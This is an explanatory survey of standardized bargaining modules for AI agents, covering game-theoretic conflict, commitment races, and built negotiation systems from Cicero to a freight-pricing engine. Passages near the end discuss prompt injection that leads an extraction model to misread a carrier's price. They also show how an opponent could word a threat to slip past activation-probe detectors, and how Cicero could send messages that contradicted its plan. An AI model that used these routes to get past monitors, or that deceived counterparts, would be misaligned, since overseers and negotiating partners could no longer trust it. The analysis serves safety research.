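# Standardized bargaining modules inside learned AI agents

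## What a bargaining module is and where the idea came from

A bargaining module is an explicit procedure, separate from an AI agent's learned model, that makes the agent's decisions in negotiation or conflict. Everything else the agent does still comes from training. In the standardized version, developers who build their systems independently all install the same module, so that their agents settle conflicts by a rule that each side can read and check. The proposal comes from a small literature on conflict between powerful AI systems and draws on game theory and 1990s work on negotiation between computers.

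Suppose two companies have to divide 100 hours on a shared computing cluster for the coming week. Each sends an AI agent to negotiate, and the agents come from different developers. If the agents don't reach a deal by midnight, the hours go to someone else and the companies can use only their own machines, which are worth 20 cluster hours to company A and 10 to company B.

Suppose first that the agents rely on learned behaviour. Agent A trained against counterparts that took each side's fallback into account, and it refuses anything below 55 hours. Agent B trained among agents that split things down the middle, and it refuses anything below 50. Either demand would look fair to a bystander, but together they exceed the 100 hours available by five. The agents reach no deal by midnight, so the companies get 20 and 10 hours, and the other 70 are lost.

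If both agents have the same module, it takes over from the learned model, reads in the two fallbacks, gives each company hours equal to its fallback and splits the remaining 70 equally. Company A gets 55 hours and company B gets 45, which is five fewer than B's agent would have demanded but 35 more than B had when the talks failed. Either company can check the arithmetic. But the result depends on the fallback figures, and company A would gain by exaggerating its spare machines, so a real module would need a way to verify the figures.

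Game theorists call this dispute a *bargaining problem* because several agreements would leave both companies better off than no agreement, but the companies rank them differently. The *disagreement point* is what each gets if talks fail, here 20 hours for A and 10 for B. A party's *reservation value* is the worst deal it would accept. For a company that cares only about computing time, this equals its fallback, so any split of the 100 hours that gives A between 20 and 90 could in principle work. Every split that uses all 100 hours is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning one company can gain only if the other loses. A split of 50 and 40 is not Pareto-optimal because it leaves ten hours idle. Many splits are Pareto-optimal, and a *bargaining rule* is a formula or procedure for picking one. The companies are the agents' *principals*, the parties the agents act for.

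A *commitment* is a binding restriction on one's own later choices. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits Schelling with first clarifying, in 1956, how giving up freedom of choice can help a bargainer. If agent A binds itself to refuse anything below 70 hours, and agent B can verify this, B's best remaining option is to take 30, because that is more than the 10 it would have without a deal. If B cannot verify it, A's announcement is only a claim. If B has meanwhile bound itself to refuse anything below 50, no split satisfies both agents, and each company is left with only its own machines.

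### From standards committees to bargaining modules

People wanted a common bargaining procedure before today's learned agents existed. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Rules of Encounter*, a book on designing negotiation conventions for computers, dealt with machines that separate designers program to pursue separate goals. They imagined a standards meeting where engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony choose the rules by which their digital assistants will schedule appointments with one another. One engineer wants quick agreements, even if they are not the best available, while another cares most that nobody's agent can manipulate the others. The researchers' job was to work out what each candidate set of rules would do, and the companies would then choose.

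Two years later, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguished between a protocol and a strategy. The protocol fixes which deals the agents may make and the order of offers and counter-offers. The strategy is how one agent acts within those rules. In their view, a good protocol should produce efficient deals, take few resources to run, need no central decision-maker and treat the agents alike. It should also be stable, meaning that no company gains by building a more manipulative agent. These aims can conflict. When agents could hide how much their goals were worth to them, the stricter of two mechanisms was more stable but less efficient than the more tolerant one. The analysis was theoretical and left aside the problem of computing the deals.

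They also thought computers suited game theory unusually well, because a program fixes in advance how a player will respond, which human players never fully do. This describes hand-written programs better than learned agents. A trained network also fixes the agent's responses, but its developer cannot read them off the network, and so cannot promise at a standards meeting what the agent will do in a dispute. A bargaining module would let developers know and promise the agent's responses again for one narrow part of its behaviour, where a surprise would do the most harm.

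The turn to powerful AI came with Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent vast suffering from advanced AI. "Transformative" AI would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton started from the study of war, where the standard explanations for why rational parties fight are that they hide information from each other or cannot commit to a settlement. A third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, looks weaker, as the agenda shows with an example from the political scientist Robert Powell. To use illustrative numbers, two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each. One would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 20 from the fighting whether it won or not. War is then worth 40 to the stronger country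 and 20 to the weaker. If both trust the same war simulator, they can let one simulated war decide who gets the whole territory, which raises their expected values to 60 and 40.

Clifton wanted more procedures of that kind and called them peaceful bargaining mechanisms. These are strategies that avoid conflict and that rational agents prefer to strategies that do not. A section of the agenda, posted by the Effective Altruism Foundation, sketches one. If two agents each commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up a prize, both end up carrying out their threats. Each could instead commit to carrying out the threat only if the other refuses a particular split of the prize, chosen by a bargaining rule. When both use the same rule, each expects more from the split than from the original contest of threats, and neither carries out its threat. Clifton called the mechanism brittle because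 it depends on a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal and fails if the agents use different rules or estimate the payoffs even slightly differently.

A few months later, *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) shifted the problem to the developers. Their choice of which agent to deploy is itself a move in a game, and an agent that is safe alone may be dangerous alongside another developer's agent. Developers who could not agree on whole designs might at least agree on bargaining procedures for the highest-stakes encounters, which would amount to a standardized module, though the paper does not call it that.

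The term "bargaining-relevant modules" comes from Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (March 2021), which considers what AI developers could coordinate on. In current machine learning, an agent's rule for judging offers may exist only implicitly, spread through what the network has learned, so developers would mostly have to agree on rewards, training environments or limits on what the agents can learn. If the systems are modular, however, Torges suggests that developers could coordinate on the modules that matter for bargaining. Torges also describes a path that requires no agreement, in which a third party builds a module and every developer adopts it because it performs well. The article gives each idea only a sentence or so, and Torges does not count on the second happening. In the same month, Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, addressed the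 possibility that agents have different models of the dispute, a problem that any such module would face.

### Why alignment may not prevent bargaining failure

One objection is that AI systems would not need bargaining modules if they did what their developers wanted, since no developer wants a war.

Torges answers with the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, but they still came close to one because agreeing on the worst outcome did not settle which side would give way. The Center on Long-Term Risk made the same point in 2021 by listing five possible causes of conflict between AI systems. Four can affect agents that serve their principals faithfully: misjudging the other side's strength or resolve, being unable to commit to a deal, misreading what the other side has done, and making incompatible commitments.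 Only the fifth, agents that have no motive to seek agreement or that want to do harm, looks like a failure of alignment.

Greater intelligence does not obviously help either. Torges uses the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people would rather attend any concert together than go alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both understand the game perfectly, but nothing in it determines which concert they should choose. The cluster dispute is similar in that neither agent made a mistake in reasoning. An agent could avoid the problem by accepting every offer, but then anyone could exploit it, and its developer would be unlikely to tolerate that. Beliefs can conflict as demands do. If one side thinks its threat is credible and the other thinks it is a bluff, greater intelligence would not necessarily resolve the disagreement, because the evidence about a secretive opponent fits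 many reasonable starting assumptions.

Torges argues that a clever agent might turn down an offer even when refusal means disaster, because a standing policy of refusing unfair offers protects it from exploitation. Torges suggests that AI systems could pick up such a policy from evolution-like training or by imitating people. People show this behavior in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split. Both get nothing if the second player rejects it, yet people typically reject splits they find unfair. What people offer depends on where they grew up. Torges cites experiments by Henrich and colleagues in which Western university students offered 42 to 48 percent on average, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. If upbringing gives people different bargaining norms, separate training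 runs might do the same to AI systems. There is less evidence that people with different norms bargain worse *with each other*, and Torges calls it weak because ordinary distrust of strangers would produce the same result.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) imagines two AI systems, each at human level or better, that resolve early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are well-regarded formulas for a fair split. Years later the systems meet and end up in all-out war. The scenario is hypothetical, and Kokotajlo labelled the post's claims as weakly held.

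Torges gives a good reply to all this: advanced agents may be reasonable. They could notice that their rules differ, discuss what a fair rule would have to satisfy, and settle on something both can accept. Torges has three doubts about this. First, nothing guarantees that training will favour this kind of reasoning. Second, an agent may have fixed its preferences before the conversation starts. Third, choosing a rule favours one side over the other, so the agents must also bargain over how to choose it, which leads to "incompatibility problems all the way down".

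The regress shows only that agreement is not guaranteed, and people do settle on procedures that favour somebody. In the cluster dispute, the two rules differ by five hours and the agents would lose 70 by failing to agree, so two agents still free to talk would have good reason to concede the five hours. The regress is a more serious concern when training or an early commitment has already fixed what the agents will refuse. Kokotajlo's story depends on this condition. Torges's case for acting early does too, and it also assumes that developers today know too little about who would gain from which rule to fight hard over it.

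Even the Center on Long-Term Risk, which is among those most worried about these conflicts, expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though not with overwhelming probability, according to its April 2026 agenda. These are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. They appeal to the Center partly because they don't require agents to agree on a fair split, which even advanced systems might fail to do. A standardized module that picks the split requires more agreement.

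### Explicit, shared and in charge

"Standardized bargaining module" bundles three claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

The module is *explicit*, meaning that anyone with access can read its rule and work out what it will select. If a developer wrote such a rule but kept it for its own agents, they would still clash with other developers' agents.

A bargaining module is shared between agents. Agents can share a way of bargaining even if nobody can read it, as two copies of the same trained network do. Sharing only the training procedure is not enough because, as Torges notes, random differences at the start of training can produce incompatible rules.

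The module also has *authority*, meaning that the agent does what the module selects. The agenda that the Effective Altruism Foundation posted illustrates how this can go wrong. Two robots play a one-shot game by pressing buttons, and each can inspect the other's source code. Even if a robot's code is flawless and cooperative, the robot can still press the other button unless something verifies that the code's output controls its finger. A learned agent would pose the same problem if it could consult a bargaining module and then disregard the module's choice.

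### What exists so far

The working systems closest to a bargaining module are mostly price negotiators and laboratory prototypes. In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk described a prototype in which separately trained agents that favoured different bargaining rules used another protocol to agree on a shared rule. It called this a partial solution. No comparable test exists for the powerful systems the proposal is about. The case for using bargaining modules in those systems rests on toy games, analogies with people and states, and argument.

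In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that collaborative game specification and surrogate goals (added goals that draw threats toward something harmless to lose) were too poorly understood to say confidently how promising they were. In its April 2026 agenda, the Center was still planning to test whether current models endorse rash commitments, and it reported that, in its experience, the models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements. The Center also wrote in that agenda that powerful AI systems might be able to make credible commitments, for example by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Such a subagent would be close to a bargaining module.

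## Separating the bargaining decision from the learned model

In an agent with a bargaining module, the learned model handles the language and the module makes the decision. Suppose company B's agent works this way in the cluster dispute, and company A's agent writes to it, "We can't go below 55 hours, but at 55 we'd sign tonight."

1. B's learned model reads the message and turns it into a short record: company A offers a split of 55 and 45.
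2. The learned model passes this record to the module, along with anything else the rule needs, here the two fallbacks of 20 and 10 hours.
3. The module applies its rule and returns a decision, which can be an offer, an acceptance, a rejection or a walkout. The rule also gives 55 and 45, so the module accepts.
4. The learned model puts the acceptance into words.

The decision binds the agent because the learned model has no other way to make or accept an offer. Even if training would have led the model to hold out for 50 hours, that no longer matters. This is weaker than a commitment in the bargaining sense because company A cannot yet verify any of this.

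The structured record also makes clear which statements are offers. A seller who mentions that a similar bike went for 200 dollars may be making an offer or just talking about the market. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had language models make offers through a software command and chat through a separate channel, so that only the command counted as an offer. One learned model still chooses both the offers and the chat, so the design has the interface of a bargaining module but no separate module behind it. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, a program decides the simulated counterpart's move and price before a language model writes the message. The model is prompted to repeat the exact price and add no new information. It returns only a message, so a bad sentence could mislead the other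 side but could not change the recorded price.

Language models have been better at understanding a negotiation than at conducting one, which is one reason to separate the two jobs. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that they can infer what the other side wants but don't reliably use this to make good offers. Bergemann and colleagues describe leading models that accept deals at a loss or fail to walk away when no good deal exists. Training can fix some of this. A 30-billion-parameter model in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) stopped selling below cost altogether after training. An argument for modules may therefore not last if it depends on learned models bargaining badly. A more durable argument is that a developer can show other developers a formula and prove things about it.

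The evidence on separation comes from built systems, most of which haggle over prices in simulations.

### From dialogue acts to fixed offers

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) separates a negotiator's choice of offers from its choice of words because end-to-end negotiators, which choose both together, did poorly when trained to get good prices. Their dialogue deteriorated, and one repeated itself so much that three sentences made up 81.6 percent of its messages.

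The alternative had three parts. A parser turned each incoming message into a "coarse dialogue act" such as propose(price=150), a manager chose the next act, and a generator found a sentence that a person had written in a similar situation and filled in the new price. The parser used very simple, explicit rules based on keywords and dollar signs. It could not classify "no problem, that works" as agreement because the message contains "no".

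In most versions the manager was a trained network, so giving the decision its own component did not make the decision readable. In a hybrid version, a learned model chose the kind of move and written rules set the price. The hybrid's counteroffers were halfway between the two sides' current proposals, and it rejected any offer worse than its bottom line.

The researchers hired people online to haggle with each system over second-hand goods from Craigslist. They scored prices so that 1 was the agent's own target and 0 was halfway between the two sides' targets. The hybrid averaged 0.23 and the basic end-to-end negotiator −0.32, and both reached a deal in 75 percent of negotiations. A modular version whose manager was trained purely for price scored 1.00 but reached a deal in only 22 percent. Its simulated training partner conceded if the agent held firm for a few rounds, whereas real people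 got annoyed. Separating the bargaining decision let the developers use a rule for it, but the separation didn't help when they used a badly trained network instead.

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, put a planner in charge of a language model. Cicero plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, with nothing to hold them to their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how the planner predicts each player's policy, meaning the probability of each possible move. It assumes that player *i* chooses a policy π_i to maximize

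$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

The first term is the player's expected payoff, given what everyone else does. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from τ_i, a learned prediction of what a human would do in that position after that conversation. Cicero then picks its own best reply using a smaller λ, so it models the other players as acting much like people but can depart further from human play itself.

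The planner passes the chosen moves, both Cicero's own and those it seeks from the player it is addressing, to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, which writes a message to match. In one position, Cicero plays France and has offered England a truce. When England asks only that France pull back a fleet, the planner does so. When England asks France to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland, the planner pulls back the fleet but leaves the armies in place, because moving them would expose France to attack. England's messages can change the planner's prediction of England's moves, but the planner still evaluates whether each of its own moves is worth making.

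Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero's average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents. Experts judged 92.86 percent of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, versus 83.33 percent when the language model saw the board but not the plan. In a test, a filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65 percent of them, so Cicero could still send some.

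Cicero's planner is only partly explicit. Anyone can read the algorithm, but the value estimates and the predictions of human play come from trained networks, so a reader could not tell from the code alone what Cicero will do. Cicero also revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, so telling another player its plan did not commit Cicero to following it.

Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, replaced the planner with a line of arithmetic. They first had 14 language models act as buyers for 930 Amazon products, each with a private budget, against an early ChatGPT model as the seller. The prompt told the buyers to stay within budget, yet all 14 lost money overall. They also opened too high, with average first bids between 81 and 100 percent of the budget. The researchers' remedy, OG-Narrator, takes the price out of the model's hands. On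 turn *t* of at most *t_m*, the buyer offers

$$p = \left(0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{t}{t_m}\right) \times \text{budget}$$

With a budget of 80 dollars and ten turns, the offers go 40, 44, 48 and so on. The program accepts as soon as the seller asks for *p* or less, and the language model only writes the sentence that contains the number. Since *p* never exceeds the budget, the buyer cannot overpay. The instruction in the prompt had failed to prevent overpaying.

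With OG-Narrator, the deal rate of the model Yi-34B rose from 33.66 to 89.59 percent where a mutually profitable price existed. The rate for Phi-2, a small coding model with no chat training, rose from 13.64 to 88.08 percent. But these gains owe at least as much to an easily exploited seller as to a good formula. The buyers took more than 100 percent of the available profit, which can only happen if the seller sells below cost. Yi-34B's deal rate also rose from 12.82 to 75 percent when the seller's cost was at or above the buyer's budget, so that no sensible deal existed.

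### Designs that stop partway

Some later systems make only part of the decision explicit. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that negotiates how to divide camping supplies. A language model picks a number that sets how selfish the agent will be. A standard optimization program turns the number into candidate offers, and the language model scores them to choose one. Under written rules, the agent accepts any offer worth at least as much to it as its own last offer, and it walks away after three turns without a concession.

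On agreed deals, the agent averaged 24.31 points, against 20.75 for a version without the offer-optimizing procedure. But it walked out of 16 percent of negotiations, compared with 4 percent for the other version. With walkouts included, the agent averaged 21.22 points against the other version's 20.12, while its partner averaged 12.98 instead of 16.36. The two sides' combined score was therefore lower, so making part of the decision explicit did not make the agent more cooperative.

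Reading the other side's offer correctly can matter more than choosing the price. *FishBargain* (Kong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for sellers on Xianyu, a large second-hand marketplace in China, which thousands of sellers tried. A language model picks the type of move, and a random draw between two limits sets the price. A separate step works out what price the buyer is offering, including in messages such as "How about a 20% discount?" With GPT-4o judging when a deal had happened, adding this step alone raised the success rate from 0.553 to 0.682, and the full system reached 0.693. A bargaining module depends on the same step because it can only act on the figures it receives.

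Explicit rules for checking a deal are also different from explicit rules for deciding what to agree to. In the simulated trade talks of *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), language models plan and talk, and a fixed program checks whether the signed terms are valid. The program can reject a tariff deal that names the wrong exporter, but it does not assess whether a valid deal is wise. A simple prompted agent reached agreement 75 percent of the time but scored only 57.1 on the simulation's index of economic health, compared with 68.8 for an agent that learned from the outcomes of its earlier deals.

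*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) describes a freight-rate engine that separates the bargaining decision from the learned model most cleanly. A formula determines every pricing decision, and the language model is optional and only translates.

| Design | Reading the other side | Deciding | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
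| He and colleagues, hybrid version | Written rules | Learned choice of move, written rule for the price | Stored human sentences |
| Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero | Learned | Explicit planner using learned values and predictions | Learned, with filters |
| Xia and colleagues, OG-Narrator | Seller states price in a fixed format | Formula and acceptance rule | Learned |
| Kwon and colleagues, ASTRA | Mostly learned | Learned settings, explicit solver, learned final choice, written rules for accepting and leaving | Learned |
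| Kong and colleagues, FishBargain | Learned | Learned choice of move, random draw for the price | Learned |
| Kong and colleagues, TradeWar | Mostly learned | Learned, with written validity checks | Learned |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Offers arrive as commands | Learned | Learned |
| Nguyen and colleagues, freight engine | Language model, if used | Formula and acceptance rule | Language model or templates |

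### The freight engine, worked through

A freight broker finds trucks for companies with goods to ship and tries to pay the carrier, the trucking firm, as little as possible. For each load, a pricing model gives the broker a floor *r_min*, a target *r_target* and a ceiling *r_max*. The broker starts near the floor and raises its offer towards the target. In round *t* of *T*, the offer is

$$\text{offer}(t) = r_{\min} + \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}\,(r_{\text{target}} - r_{\min})$$

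The broker makes most of its concessions late when the number β is below 1 and early when it is above 1. Designers of older systems picked β in advance, but the freight engine calculates it as 3 divided by the percentage spread between the floor and the target. The broker therefore concedes early when its margin is thin, because it has little to gain from holding out, and waits longer when its margin is wide.

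For a load with a floor of $2,000, a target of $2,060 and ten rounds, the spread is 3 percent, so β is 1 and the offers rise in equal steps of $6. In round 5, the broker offers $2,030.

Then the pricing model lowers the target to 2,040. The spread is now 2 percent, and β becomes 1.5. The plain formula gives about 2,028.5 for round 6, which is less than the broker's last offer. Freight carriers see lowering an offer as bad faith, and a common convention in automated bargaining forbids it.

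The engine avoids the retreat by finding the point on the new curve that matches its last offer. It has conceded 30 dollars out of a new range of 40, a fraction of 0.75, which the curve reaches at round 10 × 0.75^1.5, or about 6.5. It rounds this up to 7, so in round 6 it offers the new curve's value for round 7, about 2,031.5. It then moves one step along the curve each round, offering about 2,034.5 in round 7 and 2,037.3 in round 8. It reaches 2,040 in round 9, a round earlier than the plain formula would, and stays there.

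Nguyen and colleagues prove that this never produces a retraction. The curve never slopes downward, so any point at or beyond the match gives an offer at least as high as the last one, and rounding up ensures that the engine picks such a point. The proof uses only the last offer and the new curve, so it also covers any number of later revisions. If the target drops below the broker's last offer, say to 2,025, no matching point exists and the engine holds at 2,030. The engine always accepts a carrier's rate at or below its own current offer.

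This is the kind of guarantee that developers could bring to a standards meeting.

### How the engine did against a language model

To test the engine, the researchers generated synthetic loads and changed the price target once in every negotiation. In one experiment, they compared it with an end-to-end negotiator, a 20-billion-parameter language model that chose its own prices. Both faced the same five types of scripted carrier, the engine in 225 negotiations and the language model in 2,250. "Savings" in the table is the share of the range between floor and ceiling that the broker kept, counting only agreed deals.

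| Measure | Freight engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all carriers | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Savings on agreed deals | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Retractions per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |
| Agreement with cooperative carriers | 100% | 97.6% |
| Agreement with carriers that concede only near the deadline | 100% | 97.1% |
| Agreement with carriers that open very high | 24.4% | 60.9% |
| Agreement with hardline carriers | 4.4% | 32.9% |

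The overall difference in agreement is not statistically significant, but the difference in savings is. Part of the engine's advantage in savings arises because the measure excludes lost loads, and the engine lost most of the difficult ones. If a lost load counts as zero, the two brokers' savings are nearly equal, at about 0.44 and 0.45.

The experiment's set-up explains much of the gap with hardline carriers. These carriers left unless the broker's offer had risen 60 percent of the way from floor to ceiling by round 8. The engine does not raise its offers beyond the target, which was exactly halfway for the synthetic loads. Unless a price revision raised the target, no pacing of concessions could have satisfied a hardliner. The language model's prompt, by contrast, allowed it to settle above the target and encouraged it to concede faster as the deadline approached. The two brokers therefore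 differed in how much they could spend as well as in how they made decisions. An operator could let the engine go higher, but would then pay more on some loads.

The rate of 2.64 retractions per negotiation also needs careful interpretation, because Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left any rule against retractions out of the prompt and used a model that was small by 2026 standards. A stronger model with such a rule in its prompt might rarely retract an offer, though its developer would be relying on observed behaviour rather than proof.

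The engine's guarantee comes with fewer agreements, even when no language model is involved. In a larger test of 105,000 negotiations, the engine reached agreement in 65.1 percent, the lowest rate among the five explicit strategies compared. The closest comparison is a strategy that conceded in equal steps throughout. It had almost identical savings (0.691 against the engine's 0.690) and reached agreement in 68.4 percent of negotiations, but it retracted an offer about once in every six negotiations. A strategy that always conceded early reached agreement in 72.3 percent, with lower savings of 0.636 and more retractions.

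The engine adapted as intended, closing more deals when margins were thin and saving more when they were wide. Nguyen and colleagues call its 68.4 percent agreement rate on thin margins the highest of any strategy, but this conflicts with their own results, in which the early conceder had a 72.3 percent agreement rate that hardly varied with the margin.

The hold rule accounts for part of the loss. The engine had to hold in only 3.2 percent of its runs, mostly where margins were thinnest, and 29.7 percent of those runs ended in a deal. A broker willing to retract an offer could have lowered it to match its new target, though this would have hurt its reputation somewhat.

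In a third experiment, language models played the carriers, and the engine closed 75.8 percent of 6,750 negotiations without a retraction. Much of the improvement came from the hardliners, which agreed 52.9 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the models playing them sometimes failed to walk away when they were supposed to. If so, the result is weak evidence of how the engine would do against determined opponents.

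The broker in that experiment sent template messages, and the scripted carriers in the others communicated in numbers, so none of the three experiments tested a language model as the engine's translator. This matters for Nguyen and colleagues' claim that the design resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a language model inside an ordinary message. They argue that it does so because the pricing formula never processes the carrier's text. But the formula needs the carrier's price, which a language model would extract in a full system. If a carrier asks for 2,300 dollars and the model extracts 2,030, the engine may accept a price the carrier never offered.

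The freight engine meets the definition of a bargaining module, but it is private and works best if the other side doesn't know its rule. A carrier that knew the formula could refuse every offer until the last round and collect the full target. A seller facing Xia and colleagues' buyer could likewise hold out for nearly the whole budget. A standardized module would need a rule that still works when both sides know it.

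## Deciding when the module takes over

Every message the freight engine receives is about the price of a load, so it doesn't need to detect when it is negotiating. A general-purpose agent spends most of its time on other work, so if it has a bargaining module, it also needs a *trigger*, a test that determines whether a situation goes to the module. The trigger can err by sending the module routine work that the learned model may do better, or by leaving the learned model to handle disputes the module is meant for.

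Many disputes are not called "negotiation". DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) uses "bargaining" in Schelling's broad sense, which covers any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. This includes litigation and algorithmic trading, and it would include two AI systems deciding what goes into the specification of a successor they train together.

Timing makes the problem worse. In DiGiovanni's theoretical model, agents exchange demands only in the last phase. By then, an agent may have committed itself never to accept less than half, or cut itself off from learning what the other side has committed to. Suppose company A's agent makes a verifiable commitment on Monday to refuse anything below 70 cluster hours, and the two companies first discuss the cluster on Thursday. If B's trigger fires only when an offer arrives, it fires three days late. B's module can still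 propose a 55-45 split, but A's agent can no longer accept it. To be useful, the trigger would have to fire on Monday, when nobody has asked for anything and the stakes are hard to see.

### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a list of action types. *A2H* (2026), a protocol for when AI agents should contact people, has a manifest that marks irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, as needing approval. Two developers can adopt the same list, and an outsider can check that they did. But a conflict depends on who else is involved, which a list of action types leaves out. An agent that deletes its own company's old database would trigger the module without being in dispute with anyone. The list could also miss a threat, because a threat is only a message, and it could miss the cluster dispute, where the damage occurs because both agents fail to act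 by midnight.

A threshold on stakes can cover inaction if something estimates what the agent stands to lose. Current designs mostly use quantities that are easier to measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that sends a decision to a human if the agent's chance of success is too low, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if it costs more than a set spending limit. Anyone can check a spending limit, but the likely loss from a dispute that goes badly is a guess, which in most designs the learned model would have to make. A threshold can also miss a large dispute that arrives in small pieces, as when an agent gives up one hour a week and never crosses a ten-hour threshold.

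High stakes are also much more common than conflict. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, had a language model rate about 250,000 conversations on the Claude.ai website by how reversible, how public and how consequential the task was. Among conversations with an actionable task, 12 percent were high-stakes, rising to about 24 percent in legal and financial guidance. These were people talking to a chatbot, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents will face high stakes. But they do show that a stakes test picks up cases such as a request for help with a regulatory filing, where the person has a lot to lose and may have nobody to bargain with.

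A learned classifier can use context, so it might recognise a politely worded threat that no list contains. But nobody can read the rule it learns, which brings back the opacity the module was meant to remove. Developers who trained their own classifiers would also get different results in borderline cases, so a standard would have to specify one classifier for everyone.

Deciding when to act on a forecast of trouble is a separate problem from making the forecast accurate. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) study systems that predict whether an online conversation will turn into personal attacks. Existing systems raise an alert whenever an attack looks likely enough, ignoring the chance that the conversation will recover. Separating the decision to alert from the estimate of likelihood substantially reduced false positives without making the forecasts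 less accurate. A bargaining trigger could also wait, since a tense opening may resolve itself in the next message, but waiting is riskier when that message could contain a binding commitment.

The last option is to let either party request the module and oblige the other to comply. This needs no detector, but it misses disputes that neither side has noticed, and each side has a reason to ask only when the module's rule favors it. In the cluster dispute, B's agent hopes for at least 50 hours and the module would give it 45, so B won't ask, but A probably will. When two parties divide a fixed amount, a rule that is bad for one tends to be good for the other, so a right of request would bring in most disputes that both sides notice, including trivial ones. A small fee for asking might keep the trivial ones out. Requiring both sides to agree would be worse, because B could then block the module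 in this dispute.

A sensible standard would probably combine these. The right of request would account for most takeovers, a short list would cover binding commitments and explicit threats, and a classifier would look for conflicts that both sides had overlooked. A third party could also monitor the negotiation. In *ProMediate* (2025), a separate mediator agent follows a negotiation among simulated people and decides when to step in. A mediator would give both sides the same signal, though it could only react to what the parties let it see.

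### How likely a conflict must be

Any trigger that works with probabilities needs a cut-off. Let *p* be the probability that the situation is a high-stakes conflict, *c* the cost of a needless handover and *L* the loss from a missed one. Handing over costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and not handing over costs *pL*. The agent should therefore hand over when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to

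$$p > \frac{c}{c+L}$$

The loss *c* from a needless handover includes delay, a worse result on work that the learned model does well, and anything the module reveals to the other side. *L* is the extra loss from leaving a real conflict to the learned model, so it is smaller if the module would often have failed too. As *L* grows relative to *c*, the agent needs less certainty that a conflict is real before handing over. If *c* is equivalent to one cluster hour and *L* to 70, the cut-off is a probability of 1/71, or about 1.4 percent.

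High-stakes conflicts should be rare, so even an accurate detector could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one situation in 100,000 is a high-stakes conflict, and that a detector catches 99 percent of those and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the rest. In 10 million situations there are 100 conflicts. The detector catches 99 of them and also fires on 99,999 harmless situations, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

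Such a detector can still be good enough. With these numbers, handing over on every alarm is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 1,000 times *c*, which is plausible for a conflict between powerful systems. But if *L* is more than about 10 million times *c*, the agent should hand over even without an alarm, because the one conflict the detector misses outweighs needless handovers in the 9.9 million situations it correctly passes over. Detection therefore helps only when *L* is between these two thresholds. For the catastrophes that most worry the people proposing these modules, it may be better to run the module in every interaction with another agent and work on reducing the losses from needless handovers. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real base rate.

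### What detectors can do so far

The closest detectors with measured results are for high-stakes interactions in general. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activity as it processes a text. They used Llama-3.3-70B as the model and trained the probes on synthetic texts written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, chatbot conversations and tool use.

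Their headline result is a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen high-stakes text a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. But a trigger has to use one particular cut-off, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good performance there. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes texts, and the best language-model classifier caught 55 percent. If the detection rate in the base-rate example is 43 percent instead of 99 percent, about one alarm in 2,300 is real, and the trigger misses more than half of the conflicts.

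The test was also easier than the real task. Half the texts in each dataset were high-stakes, and the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones, which would be hardest for a trigger to classify. The probe sometimes made crude mistakes. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. An opponent who knew these weaknesses could word a threat to avoid the trigger.

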